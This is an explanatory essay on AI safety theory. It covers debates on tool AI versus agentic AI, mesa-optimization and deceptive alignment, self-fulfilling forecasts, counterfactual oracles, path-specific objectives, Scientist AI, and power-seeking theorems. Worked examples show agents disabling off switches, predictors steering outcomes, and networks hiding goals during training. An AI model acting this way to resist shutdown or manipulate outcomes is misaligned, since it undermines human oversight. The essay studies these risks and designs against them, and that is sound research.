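1. Evolution shaped human beings in harsh surroundings and competitive groups, so in them intelligence developed alongside a drive for power.
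2. Training a network to predict, or to prove theorems, puts much less pressure on it to pursue goals in the world.
3. An AI could therefore come to understand the world much better than people do while being much less of an agent.

He offered GPT-3 as modest evidence, since it could do many reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He also suggested training systems in settings where a long attention span brings no benefit, so that they lose track of tasks that run for weeks. His clearest example was a system that learns to prove mathematical theorems, which he expected could go far beyond human level without having any goals about the world.

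Yudkowsky gave several replies, but asked readers not to present any one of them as his main idea because he had tailored them to Ngo's questions. One was that every output of an AI has effects in the world, regardless of any comments in its code about "intellectual problems". Another was that proving theorems and getting things done require much of the same thinking. He compared this to driving, where a system trained to drive red cars very well would also be able to drive blue ones. Similarly, human brains evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes and dealing with other people, and the same abilities also worked for mathematics.

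The first of these replies is true, but it doesn't explain where an instrumental drive would come from. Google Maps changes the traffic in a city when thousands of drivers follow its routes, and Gwern notes that drivers in Los Angeles regularly complain about it. But a program that picks the fastest route for each driver isn't choosing routes because of their effect on the city. Yudkowsky describes a powerful mind that is already "unaligned" and then gets an output channel, which doesn't explain how the mind came to have its goal.

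Yudkowsky's point about red and blue cars is an attempt to explain where a goal could come from. He argued that one ability can be close to another, and added that a system able to drive blue cars may never have driven one. If he is right, a strong theorem prover might need only a small change to become a strong planner in the world. That would make a training accident or a deliberate modification more dangerous, but it would not show that the unmodified prover seeks anything.

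The two disagreed less about theorem proving than their general statements suggest. Yudkowsky thought a system might plausibly prove a famous conjecture using a huge stock of shallow patterns and a deep search. He said it would probably be much easier to build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not an agent, though he wouldn't promise that it would work. He doubted that such a prover would help much with the job he had in mind, which was preventing a catastrophe from other AI systems.

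He considered science more dangerous than mathematics for three reasons. People have to judge the results, the system has to form hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment means searching for a set-up that will have particular consequences. He placed passive science, in which the system only analyses data it did not help collect, between mathematics and active science. The system's influence on the world also increases in that order. Ngo thought that causal impact comes in degrees and that a system could have a little of it. Yudkowsky answered that the amount matters less than the abilities needed to have any at all, just as someone in the sixteenth century would find making one mRNA vaccine about as hard as making a hundred million.

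Ngo then proposed a planner that receives a description of a real or hypothetical situation and returns a plan that would achieve a goal there. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a coherent thing to build and said it might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that ordinary training would produce exactly this kind of planner. He also observed that if somebody gives it the actual world as its "hypothetical" situation, it becomes the dangerous planner that people feared, without any internal change.

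A planner that is given a description of a situation and scored on its plan is a borderline case between an output objective and a world-state objective. It has an output objective because its score depends only on the description and the plan, but computing that score requires a model of the world. This is still true when the description is of the real situation. If the description includes the planner's own computer, and that computer would be useful for the goal, the best plan may well include keeping it running. That step would be an instruction to whoever carries out the plan, and it would have no effect if nobody carried it out.

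Two months later Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, wrote a summary of the debate, and he and Yudkowsky argued over what follows when a system only states its plans. Shah thought this would help, because a stated plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people carrying it out to see where it leads. Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement if the plans were meant to be powerful enough to save the world. He thought a system with weaker plans would be safe but useless. They disagreed here about whether people can check a plan powerful enough to be useful. Both could accept that the planner wants nothing, and Yudkowsky preferred to avoid the word "agent".

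### What a workable plan may contain

The blogger Raemon discussed this point with the researcher John Wentworth and published a paraphrase of their conversation as *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. In it, Wentworth asks what would be on a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work.

1. Most possible plans for a hard goal don't work.
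2. Most of those that might work involve acquiring resources and reasoning about consequences.
3. Human values are complicated and take a lot of information to specify, so most ways of acquiring resources conflict with them.
4. A system that merely prints a plan likely to work will therefore probably print one that is hostile to human values.

None of these steps involves an agent. Raemon considers the reply that people could read the plans and discard the bad ones. He answers that they might not recognize the bad ones, and might have to read an enormous number of plans before finding a good one.

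The toy agent's problem illustrates Wentworth's point. Suppose a program that can only print plans searches the 10-step version with both the option to prepare and the off switch. The best plan is to prepare and to disable the switch, so the printed plan contains both standard instrumental drives. The program gets none of the resulting units, and deleting it after it prints the plan makes its answer no worse. A route planner for electric cars does something similar when it adds charging stops to a journey, although it doesn't use the electricity itself.

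A planner can produce a plan that involves seeking power without seeking power itself. One could test for the difference by giving the planner a task in which printing the best plan will get it switched off. A planner that ranks only plans will print it anyway, while one that ranks messages by their effects may print a worse plan to stay in operation. Following a power-seeking plan without understanding it can still be dangerous, whichever kind of planner produced it.

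The counting in Wentworth's argument is more doubtful, because a search doesn't pick plans at random, even if most workable plans are hostile. Suppose one plan uses only a laboratory's existing budget and has a 90% chance of success, while another first takes over the laboratory's rivals and has a 95% chance. A search for the plan most likely to succeed returns the second. A search that also penalizes resource use could return the first, and a language model trained on plans written by people might propose something like the first because it resembles those plans. Wentworth ranks plans by likelihood of success, which already favours resource seeking. Raemon wasn't sure whether training a system to give reasonable-looking plans would help or just hide the hostile parts.

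Ngo tested the argument by replacing its goal of curing cancer with others: beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form for each goal, but it clearly fails for chess, where programs already beat grandmasters without seizing anything. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem and probably for the Riemann hypothesis, and he was willing to suppose that it held for taking over the galaxy. He therefore asked why curing cancer should count as one of the dangerous goals.

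One commenter answered that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo asked why the threshold should be that level of difficulty rather than half or ten times as much. Another commenter said that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer would be unsafe even at chess, since it might hoard computing power, armour its servers and drug the grandmaster. Ngo replied that he was asking about the *first* system able to do each task. A highly capable agent might misbehave on almost any task, so its misbehaviour is weak evidence of how much agency the task requires.

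A third commenter imagined an oracle whose plan for beating a grandmaster at chess begins with asking him about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realizes that somebody knows about his affair and tries to lose gracefully. No chess engine could return this plan, because an engine returns only moves. Winning at chess can mean either finding good moves or bringing about a win by any means, and several of Ngo's tasks are ambiguous in the same way.

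| Task | An answer that is itself the solution | A plan for bringing the result about |
|---|---|---|
| Beat a grandmaster | Legal moves | Arrange the match, unsettle the opponent |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | A proof that a computer can check | Raise money, hire mathematicians, buy computers |
| Cure cancer | Only parts, such as the design of a molecule | Run trials, build factories, win approval |
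| Take over the galaxy | None | Acquire resources on a vast scale |

Wentworth's argument applies to optimizing world states and hardly at all to optimizing an output. A proof can't contain the step "buy more computers", however hard the theorem is. Whether a task can be solved by producing an output matters more here than how difficult it is. Curing cancer is a mixed case, because an AI could design molecules and leave the trials and factories to people. This fits Ngo's suggestion that human help might let less general systems achieve a great deal. Steven Byrnes makes a related distinction between preferences about future states of the world and other kinds of preferences.

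### Searches that training builds

The case in the middle column is safe only if a system trained to produce solutions searches only for solutions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the standard account of how this condition could fail. It describes training as a search that may produce a second search inside the network, and calls a network that contains such a search a *mesa-optimizer*.

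1. Training keeps whatever internal workings produce high-scoring outputs.
2. On hard and varied tasks, a network that searches as it runs may score better than one that relies on stored responses.
3. Training checks the outputs and not the goal of the inner search, so any goal that gives good outputs during training can survive.
4. A system trained on an output objective could therefore contain a search with a world-state objective.

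The last step is only a claim that this is possible. A network trained to prove theorems would score just as well if its inner search looked only for valid proofs, and that seems simpler to learn. Hubinger and colleagues also set demanding conditions for the case that worried them most, in which a network behaves well during training to protect a different goal. The network must have a goal that extends beyond the current round of training. It must also understand that training will change it, and expect the threat of change to end.

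Researchers have since found evidence that networks trained on outputs can learn to look ahead. Jenner and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), studied a strong chess network that picks a move without any external search. They could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy from the network's internal activity on suitable positions. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), found that a language model writing verse sometimes chose a rhyming word before starting the line that would end with it. When they suppressed the word inside the model, the line ended differently.

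There is also evidence that networks can learn the wrong target. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

None of these results is an instance of Hubinger's fourth step. The chess network looked ahead on the board, and the language model looked ahead to its own next line. The video-game agent pursued the wrong thing, but only inside the game, and the experiment didn't establish that it was searching at all. These results make learned search a real possibility, but they provide no evidence of a jump from the task to the outside world.

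### What theorem provers have shown

Ngo's hypothetical theorem prover now has a real counterpart in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes how a neural network proposes steps, a search explores them, and training rewards proofs that Lean accepts. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A separate DeepMind program solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to silver-medal level.

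For the hardest problems, AlphaProof spent days generating millions of variants of each one and training on them before it returned to the original. More computing time helped, as it did with the SAT solvers, and people supplied it. Like a chess engine, AlphaProof takes many steps in sequence, but its score depends only on the proof.

AlphaProof supports Ngo's view that strong mathematics doesn't require goals about the world, but only up to the level it reached, which was well short of "far beyond human". It does less to settle his dispute with Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky had suggested in 2021 that almost this design, pattern recognition inside an outer search like that of DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, might prove theorems without becoming an agent. AlphaProof also provides little evidence about whether the abilities it learned are close to those needed for planning in the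 world, because it chose only among proof steps.

Stronger results would not settle the dispute by themselves. Suppose a company published hundreds of original theorems by a model, with computer-checked proofs, but did not disclose how the model was trained or which tools it used. The proofs would show that the model could do original mathematics, but readers could not tell whether it resembled Ngo's theorem prover. A model that learned from proofs alone and used only a proof checker would be strong evidence for Ngo's view. A general-purpose agent trained on long computer tasks and equipped with a web browser would not be, because it might have been unable to learn to prove the theorems without also learning to act.

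## When a predictor has a reason to influence what it predicts

People who read a forecast can change whether it comes true, because the outcome comes later, whereas nothing readers do with a proof affects whether a proof checker accepts it. If a system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system scored on whether its forecasts come true may therefore gain by influencing events, even if it only answers questions. The dispute over tool AI left it unclear when this happens, but a simple kind of diagram makes the conditions more exact.

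### Tracing a path from the decision to the score

A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. A decision node stands for what the system chooses, a utility node for its score, and chance nodes for everything else that matters, such as a user's opinions. An arrow means that the node it starts from directly affects the node it points to. An arrow into a decision node means that the system knows the value of the starting node when it chooses.

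Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. Take a system that already makes the best decision available to it. Imagine that one node, *X*, took the value it would have had under some other decision *d*, while the actual decision stayed the same. The system has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if this changes its expected utility:

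E[ *U*, with *X* as it would be under *d* ] ≠ E[ *U* ]

The condition has to hold for every optimal way of making the decision. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram's structure is enough to determine whether such an incentive is possible, without any numerical values. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to utility.

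The earlier SAT solver's answer could lead the operator to buy more memory. If the solver is scored only on whether its assignment satisfies the formula, the causal path runs from the assignment through the operator to the memory and ends there. If it is scored on the number of formulas solved over the coming year, the path continues from the memory to utility, so the solver could have an incentive to obtain memory.

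Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a point for every click. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system can have a control incentive on those opinions. It may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so the system could earn more by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. The user's *original* opinions also affect clicks, but the system has no control incentive on them because it can't change them. It also has no control incentive on things that its posts affect but that don't affect clicks. If tired users click as often as rested ones, the system has no incentive to keep people awake, although it may do so anyway.

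The criterion depends only on what the solver's decision can affect, so a fast solver and a slow one have the same arrows in the diagram. The solver's strength matters because the definition concerns optimal decisions, which a weak solver may not find. A weak recommender, for example, may never discover that emotional users click more, and then it won't exploit an incentive that the diagram allows. A stronger one is more likely to discover this, but it still can't gain through a path that isn't in the diagram.

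A path shows that an incentive is possible, but not how large it is. Suppose a neutral post has a 10% chance of a click and a provocative post has a 7% chance. The provocative post also changes the user's opinions, so that each of the next *n* posts has an 11% chance of a click instead of 10%. The provocative post produces more clicks overall only if

0.07 + 0.11*n* > 0.10 + 0.10*n*, or equivalently *n* > 3.

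With 100 later posts, it gains about one extra click. If changing opinions left the click rate at 10%, it would gain nothing by changing them, but the arrows would look the same. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show which of two incentives is stronger.

They also note that whoever draws the diagram has to know what causes what. If a bug lets a solver's unusual output corrupt the program that checks answers, there is a path from the output through the checker to the score, whether or not the designer drew it. The criterion also takes the utility node as given, so a network that learned some other goal in training, as Hubinger and colleagues feared, would need a different diagram.

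### A forecast that changes its own outcome

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) used an earlier version of this method to study whether a question-answering system has an incentive to influence the world with its answers instead of passively predicting events. The causal path runs from the answer to its readers, then to the outcome, and then to the score.

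*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard mathematical treatment of predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict, which it calls *performative*. In one of its examples, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A small invented case shows what this does to a forecaster's incentives. A website publishes a probability *p* that a charity will reach its fundraising target. People give more readily when they expect the appeal to succeed, so publishing *p* makes the chance of success

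*q* = 0.2 + 0.5*p*.

The website measures its forecasts by squared error, (*y* − *p*)², where *y* is 1 if the charity succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expected error has two parts:

expected error = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part measures how uncertain the outcome is. The second measures how far the forecast is from the true probability.

| Published forecast | True chance once published | Error from uncertainty | Error from a wrong forecast | Total |
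|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Suppose a predictor publishes a probability *p* that a charity will reach its fundraising goal, and donors respond so that the actual probability is 0.2 + 0.5*p*. Only a forecast of 0.4 matches the probability it produces. But the expected squared error is 0.2 + 0.1*p*, so the predictor minimizes it by publishing 0, even though the charity then still has a 20% chance. That forecast is inaccurate, but it discourages donors, which makes failure more likely and the outcome easier to predict, and this reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

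The score doesn't depend on whether this is good or bad for anyone. If the same formula described a bank run, the forecaster would have the same reason to publish 0. Doing so would cut the chance of a run from 40% to 20%, and most people would be glad.

Whether a learning system ends up at 0.4 or at 0 depends on how it learns. Suppose it publishes a forecast, observes how often charities succeed, and then adopts the forecast that would have fitted those outcomes best. Starting from 0, it sees a success rate of 0.2 and publishes 0.2. The rate rises to 0.3, so it publishes 0.3, then 0.35, and so on. Each round halves the distance to 0.4, where it settles. Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point *performatively stable*, and they distinguish it from the *performatively optimal* forecast:

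stable: *p*\* = argmin over *p* of error(*p*, *q*(*p*\*))

optimal: *p* = argmin over *p* of error(*p*, *q*(*p*))

The stable forecast is the best one if the true probability stays where it is, while the optimal forecast accounts for how the probability changes with the forecast. This is close to the difference between the two readings of Karnofsky's tool. In one, the tool ranks plans, and in the other, it ranks messages by what they will cause.

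Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is well behaved and the data respond mildly enough to the model, and that it can fail to converge otherwise. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any online algorithm whose *external regret* grows more slowly than the number of rounds. External regret is how much worse the algorithm does than the best single fixed model would have done on the same data. Because the fixed model is scored on the data that actually arrived, regret doesn't measure whether other forecasts would have produced more predictable data.

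This is reassuring about many ordinary learners, but a website that chooses its forecasts by trial and error can still end up publishing 0. Suppose it publishes 0.4 for one year and 0 for another, then keeps whichever forecast had the lower average error. Given enough appeals, it will keep 0, even without a model of how donors think. Researchers have run experiments on learners that shift their own data to test when training has this effect.

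*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls the two ways to reduce error *learning* and *steering*. It also reviews performative power, a measure of how much a platform can steer people through its predictions. The diagrams leave out the size of the incentive to steer, which this measure partly captures. For example, a website that few donors read has little to gain by publishing 0, although its diagram has the same path.

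The incentive to steer grows with the predictor's influence. Suppose the chance of success were 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The stable forecast is then 0.5, with an expected error of 0.25, while publishing either 0 or 1 gives an expected error of 0.10. The only accurate forecast therefore has the highest error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar problem, in which methods that look for stable points converge on a maximum of the error they are supposed to reduce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. An engineer who took that aim literally would replace 0.5 with 0 or 1, deliberately introducing steering.

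Checking a system's accuracy does not rule out steering either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. For example, a bank's depositors might stay calm if the published chance of a run is below 50% and panic if it is higher. The actual chance of a run is 5% if they stay calm and 90% if they panic. A forecast of either 5% or 90% would be accurate once published, so the forecaster's choice between them determines whether a run is likely.

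### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

One way to remove the incentive is to reward a forecast only if nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call this design a *counterfactual oracle* in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*.

1. Someone asks about a measurable quantity, such as a company's profit, and the oracle produces an answer.
2. With some small probability, a random "erasure event" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
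3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning one that gives the highest expected score for reporting the true expected value. The oracle does best by reporting what it expects *F* to be if nobody reads the answer. Persuading a reader of anything earns nothing, because the reward is always zero when there is a reader.

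Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling. Publishing one changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6, while a published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts stayed above zero because it was still predicting what profits would have been without publication.

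The main objection is that the oracle's answer describes a world its users are not in. For warnings, this is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that will turn out to be false because somebody acts on them. The objection is stronger for questions about what people should do, such as Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the automatic system receives the result, so users must be willing to run some trials without the oracle's advice.

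A second oracle can also make the design fail. Suppose an erasure hides the first oracle's answer, and the staff then ask another oracle the same question and publish its answer. If the first oracle expects this, it will predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule is never to repeat the question after an erasure. One laboratory could follow that rule, but *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that if anyone can build one oracle, there will presumably be others. Competing firms that ask similar questions would have to coordinate their erasures.

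The automatic scorer is another weak point, because the answer still affects the reward through the scorer. The design assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the scorer, which is more plausible when the answer is a single number than when it is a long document.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to work out its answer. Users can then read every real answer, but safety depends on the system actually using that model to choose its answers.

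### Removing one path from the objective

An oracle that expects no readers ignores everything its answer could cause. A recommender can't ignore all its effects, because it is supposed to affect what people click on. Everitt and colleagues suggested a narrower change, which is to score the recommender on the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with her original opinions, instead of on her real clicks. Changing her opinions then no longer raises the score, but finding posts she already wants to read still does. The separate model has to describe the original user. If its training data come from people whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, the incentive to change opinions can return.

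In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalized this idea. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. The designer chooses a default action and estimates how the delicate part would develop under it. The agent then evaluates each action as if the delicate part developed as estimated, while everything else responds to the action normally.

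In one demonstration, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route gives a reward of 1 and a short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and gets the 10. The path-specific agent evaluates the short route as if the person were still on it, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route. The agent therefore adapts to changes in the delicate part, here the person's position, but has no reason to cause them.

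The same method would work on the off switch in the earlier toy example, where an agent has 10 steps and a one-half chance that somebody stops it after step 4. Disabling the switch takes a step and raises expected output from 7 units to 9. If the designer treats the switch as delicate, the agent has to evaluate disabling the switch as if the switch would still work afterward. It would then expect 3 units from the first four steps and an average of 3 from the remaining six, for a total of 6, which is less than the 7 it expects from leaving the switch alone.

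The most serious objection is that a system with no reason to cause harm may still cause it. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a simulated recommender. Their method slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but preferences changed even when the recommendations were completely random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method protects only things that are *stable*, meaning unlikely to be harmed by actions that don't aim at them. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions, but they say stability is hard to prove.

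Another objection is that nobody can observe what would have happened under the default action. For effects that last more than one step, experiments alone can't determine this, so the designer needs a simulation or extra assumptions. But even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on what the agent does. With a bad estimate, the agent is less useful but still gains nothing by changing the delicate part.

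### Scientist AI

The previous two designs assume that the system optimizes the reward its designers wrote. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to avoid training a system to pursue outcomes at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they proposed *Scientist AI*, a non-agentic system that could help with research and act as a guardrail on AI agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory of Scientist AI's central part, the Predictor.

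The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. Ideally, its estimate would match the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability obtained by applying the rules of probability to some initial assumptions and the data. Two features of its training are meant to keep it from becoming an agent.

The first is the form of the data. Before training, a separate process turns most text into records of who said what. "The treatment works" becomes "this author wrote that the treatment works". The claim that the treatment works becomes a separate, hidden statement, and the Predictor must estimate its probability. When people in the data express goals or try to deceive, the Predictor has to explain this behaviour and is not rewarded for imitating it.

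The second is *consequence-invariant* training. No part of the training may reward or select a Predictor because of what its published answers cause. This forbids ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes in the world. It also forbids deploying several versions of a model and keeping the one whose forecasts come true most often, which in the fundraising example would favour the version that publishes 0.

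The Predictor may still predict the effects of its own answers. A surrounding program asks it how likely an event would be if the system published *q*, and looks for a value that satisfies

*q* = Predictor(event, given that the system publishes *q*).

In the fundraising example, the only solution is 0.4. The table compares this with the other methods, assuming the charity has a 30% chance if nobody publishes anything.

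| How the system chooses its forecast | Forecast | True chance once published |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error, counting its own influence | 0 | 0.2 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Path-specific objective, with publishing nothing as the default | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Repeated retraining | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Scientist AI | 0.4 | 0.4 |

For the nervous bank, the equation has two solutions, 5% and 90%. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* lists this kind of influence as a basic problem with oracles, because advice changes the situation it is about. Bengio and colleagues reply that the surrounding program should choose between the solutions by explicit rules that people can audit, for example by preferring the one with less predicted harm. Whoever writes the rules still influences the outcome, but the Predictor doesn't make the choice. The same program withholds an answer if the Predictor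 estimates that publishing it would raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

The harder question is whether training could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective, and prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* limits how many times training can multiply that share. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. To harm 100 users of a mental-health chatbot over 100 turns each, the Predictor might have to misjudge 10,000 replies as safe. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

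Bengio and colleagues offer that number only as an illustration. It assumes that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful in the case that matters most, because a hidden goal inside the network could produce all 10,000 at once. They answer that the actual proof doesn't assume independence, that consequence-invariant training doesn't directly reward such a goal, and that the goal would have to either show up in the system's written explanations or cause a detectable pattern of errors. These are reasons to expect *C* and *R* to be small, but nobody has measured either, and Bengio and colleagues concede that neither can be directly computed in practice. Finding no dangerous Predictors in experiments wouldn't establish that *R* is small, though finding many could refute it.

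The formal version of consequence-invariance also has gaps. In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast sets the chance of each direction between one quarter and three quarters. An invariant Predictor must treat the positive and negative sides as mirror images, so it can't push the number towards 5 from both directions. It could still push the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection this condition gives depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they leave open.

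The theory also covers only the Predictor. Someone can put the Predictor inside a loop that acts on its answers, as Tallinn argued about tools, and Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't prevent this.

### Which drives need a later move

Even a system that publishes one forecast and then stops can have a reason to influence the outcome. For example, if it is forecasting whether a charity will succeed, and its answer could persuade a rich donor to guarantee that success, the system could forecast success and be right. It can therefore have a reason to direct resources, though mainly to other people, because more computing power for itself would arrive too late to improve a forecast that is already public. It may also have a reason to affect the scoring program, which still has to score the forecast after it is published.

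Survival is different because its place in the path criterion depends on the period the score covers. We can add a node for whether the system is still running tomorrow, which today's forecast may well affect, for instance by pleasing the operators. If the score covers a year of forecasts, an arrow leads from that node to the score and completes the path. There is no such arrow if the score covers only today's forecast. Everitt and colleagues' criterion still applies to a year of forecasts because it can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision.

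Even then, the direction of the incentive depends on how the score treats forecasts the system never makes. Suppose it makes one forecast a day about appeals like the charity's. If its goal is to minimize total squared error, each forecast adds at least 0.20 to the total, so it does better if the operators switch it off early. If it instead earns 1 minus the squared error for each forecast, each forecast can add as much as 0.80 to its total, and stopping early lowers that total. Both scores rank the possible forecasts for any one day in the same order.

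Another system may also make the later move. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. They insist that its reward cover one answer at a time, because otherwise it might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together. Splitting the work between two oracles can bring the problem back. If each supplies 5 bits of a 10-bit answer, and neither gets its reward until both have finished, the first can choose its half to fit what it expects from the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose scoring the first oracle and shutting it down before the second starts, which is possible only if someone can check half an answer.

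## What the power-seeking theorems assume about time and utility

Causal influence diagrams show whether a system with a known score could gain by controlling something. The *power-seeking theorems* deal instead with agents whose goals are unknown. They compare an agent's options across many possible goals and count how many of those goals favour staying switched on or gathering resources. In the best-known theorems every agent searches perfectly, so the count can depend on the time horizon and the scope of the utility function, but not on differences in optimization strength.

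### A formal measure of power

A *Markov decision process* is a standard model of an agent that acts one step at a time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. Anything that happened earlier makes no difference to those probabilities. A *reward function* *R* attaches a number to each state, and a *policy* tells the agent which action to take in each state. An agent that passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on collects

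*R*(*s*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂) + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. As γ approaches 0, the agent becomes myopic, and only the next state affects its choice. As γ approaches 1, the distant future outweighs everything else, and the agent in effect maximizes its long-run average reward.

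Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used this model to define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the most discounted reward that an agent can expect from state *s*, then

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ *V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*) ]

where the average runs over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's present position, which it can no longer change. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

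Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent in a state with no exit receives that state's reward forever. The reward averages 1/2, so the state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can move to any of three such states can choose the one with the highest reward, which averages 3/4.

### Shutdown or the hub

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a hub. From the hub it must move on to one of three rooms, and it stays for ever in the room it picks. Let *d* be the reward of the shutdown state, *h* the reward of the hub, and *m* the largest of the three rooms' rewards. After cancelling a common factor, the agent compares

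shutdown: *d*

hub: (1 − γ)*h* + γ*m*

When the distant future dominates, the comparison is between *d* and *m*. Each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for one quarter of reward functions. When only the next state counts, the comparison is between *d* and *h*, and shutdown is best for half. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for a share of 1/2 − γ/4.

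| Discount factor γ | Share of reward functions for which shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| near 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 27.5% |
| near 1 | 25% |

The agent finds the best policy in every row, so the difference between rows comes entirely from the horizon. The difference would be larger with more rooms. With 99 rooms, shutdown is best for only 1% of reward functions when the distant future dominates, but still for half when only the next state counts.

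Better search makes shutdown less likely in this example, but only for an agent that cares about where it ends up. With a long horizon, an agent that examines one of the three rooms before deciding shuts down for 1/2 of reward functions. The fraction falls to 1/3 if it examines two rooms and 1/4 if it examines all three. A myopic agent shuts down for half of reward functions however many rooms it examines.

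The hub has a power of 3/4 and the shutdown state has a power of 1/2 at every discount factor. A myopic agent still enters the hub only half the time, so an agent can be able to gain more power without tending to do so.

### The symmetry behind "most"

Turner and colleagues don't need rewards to be independent. They take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. They say that "most" reward functions favour an option if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour that option as favour the alternative. In the hub example, with a long horizon and no tied rewards, shutdown has the highest reward of the four final states in exactly a quarter of the shuffles.

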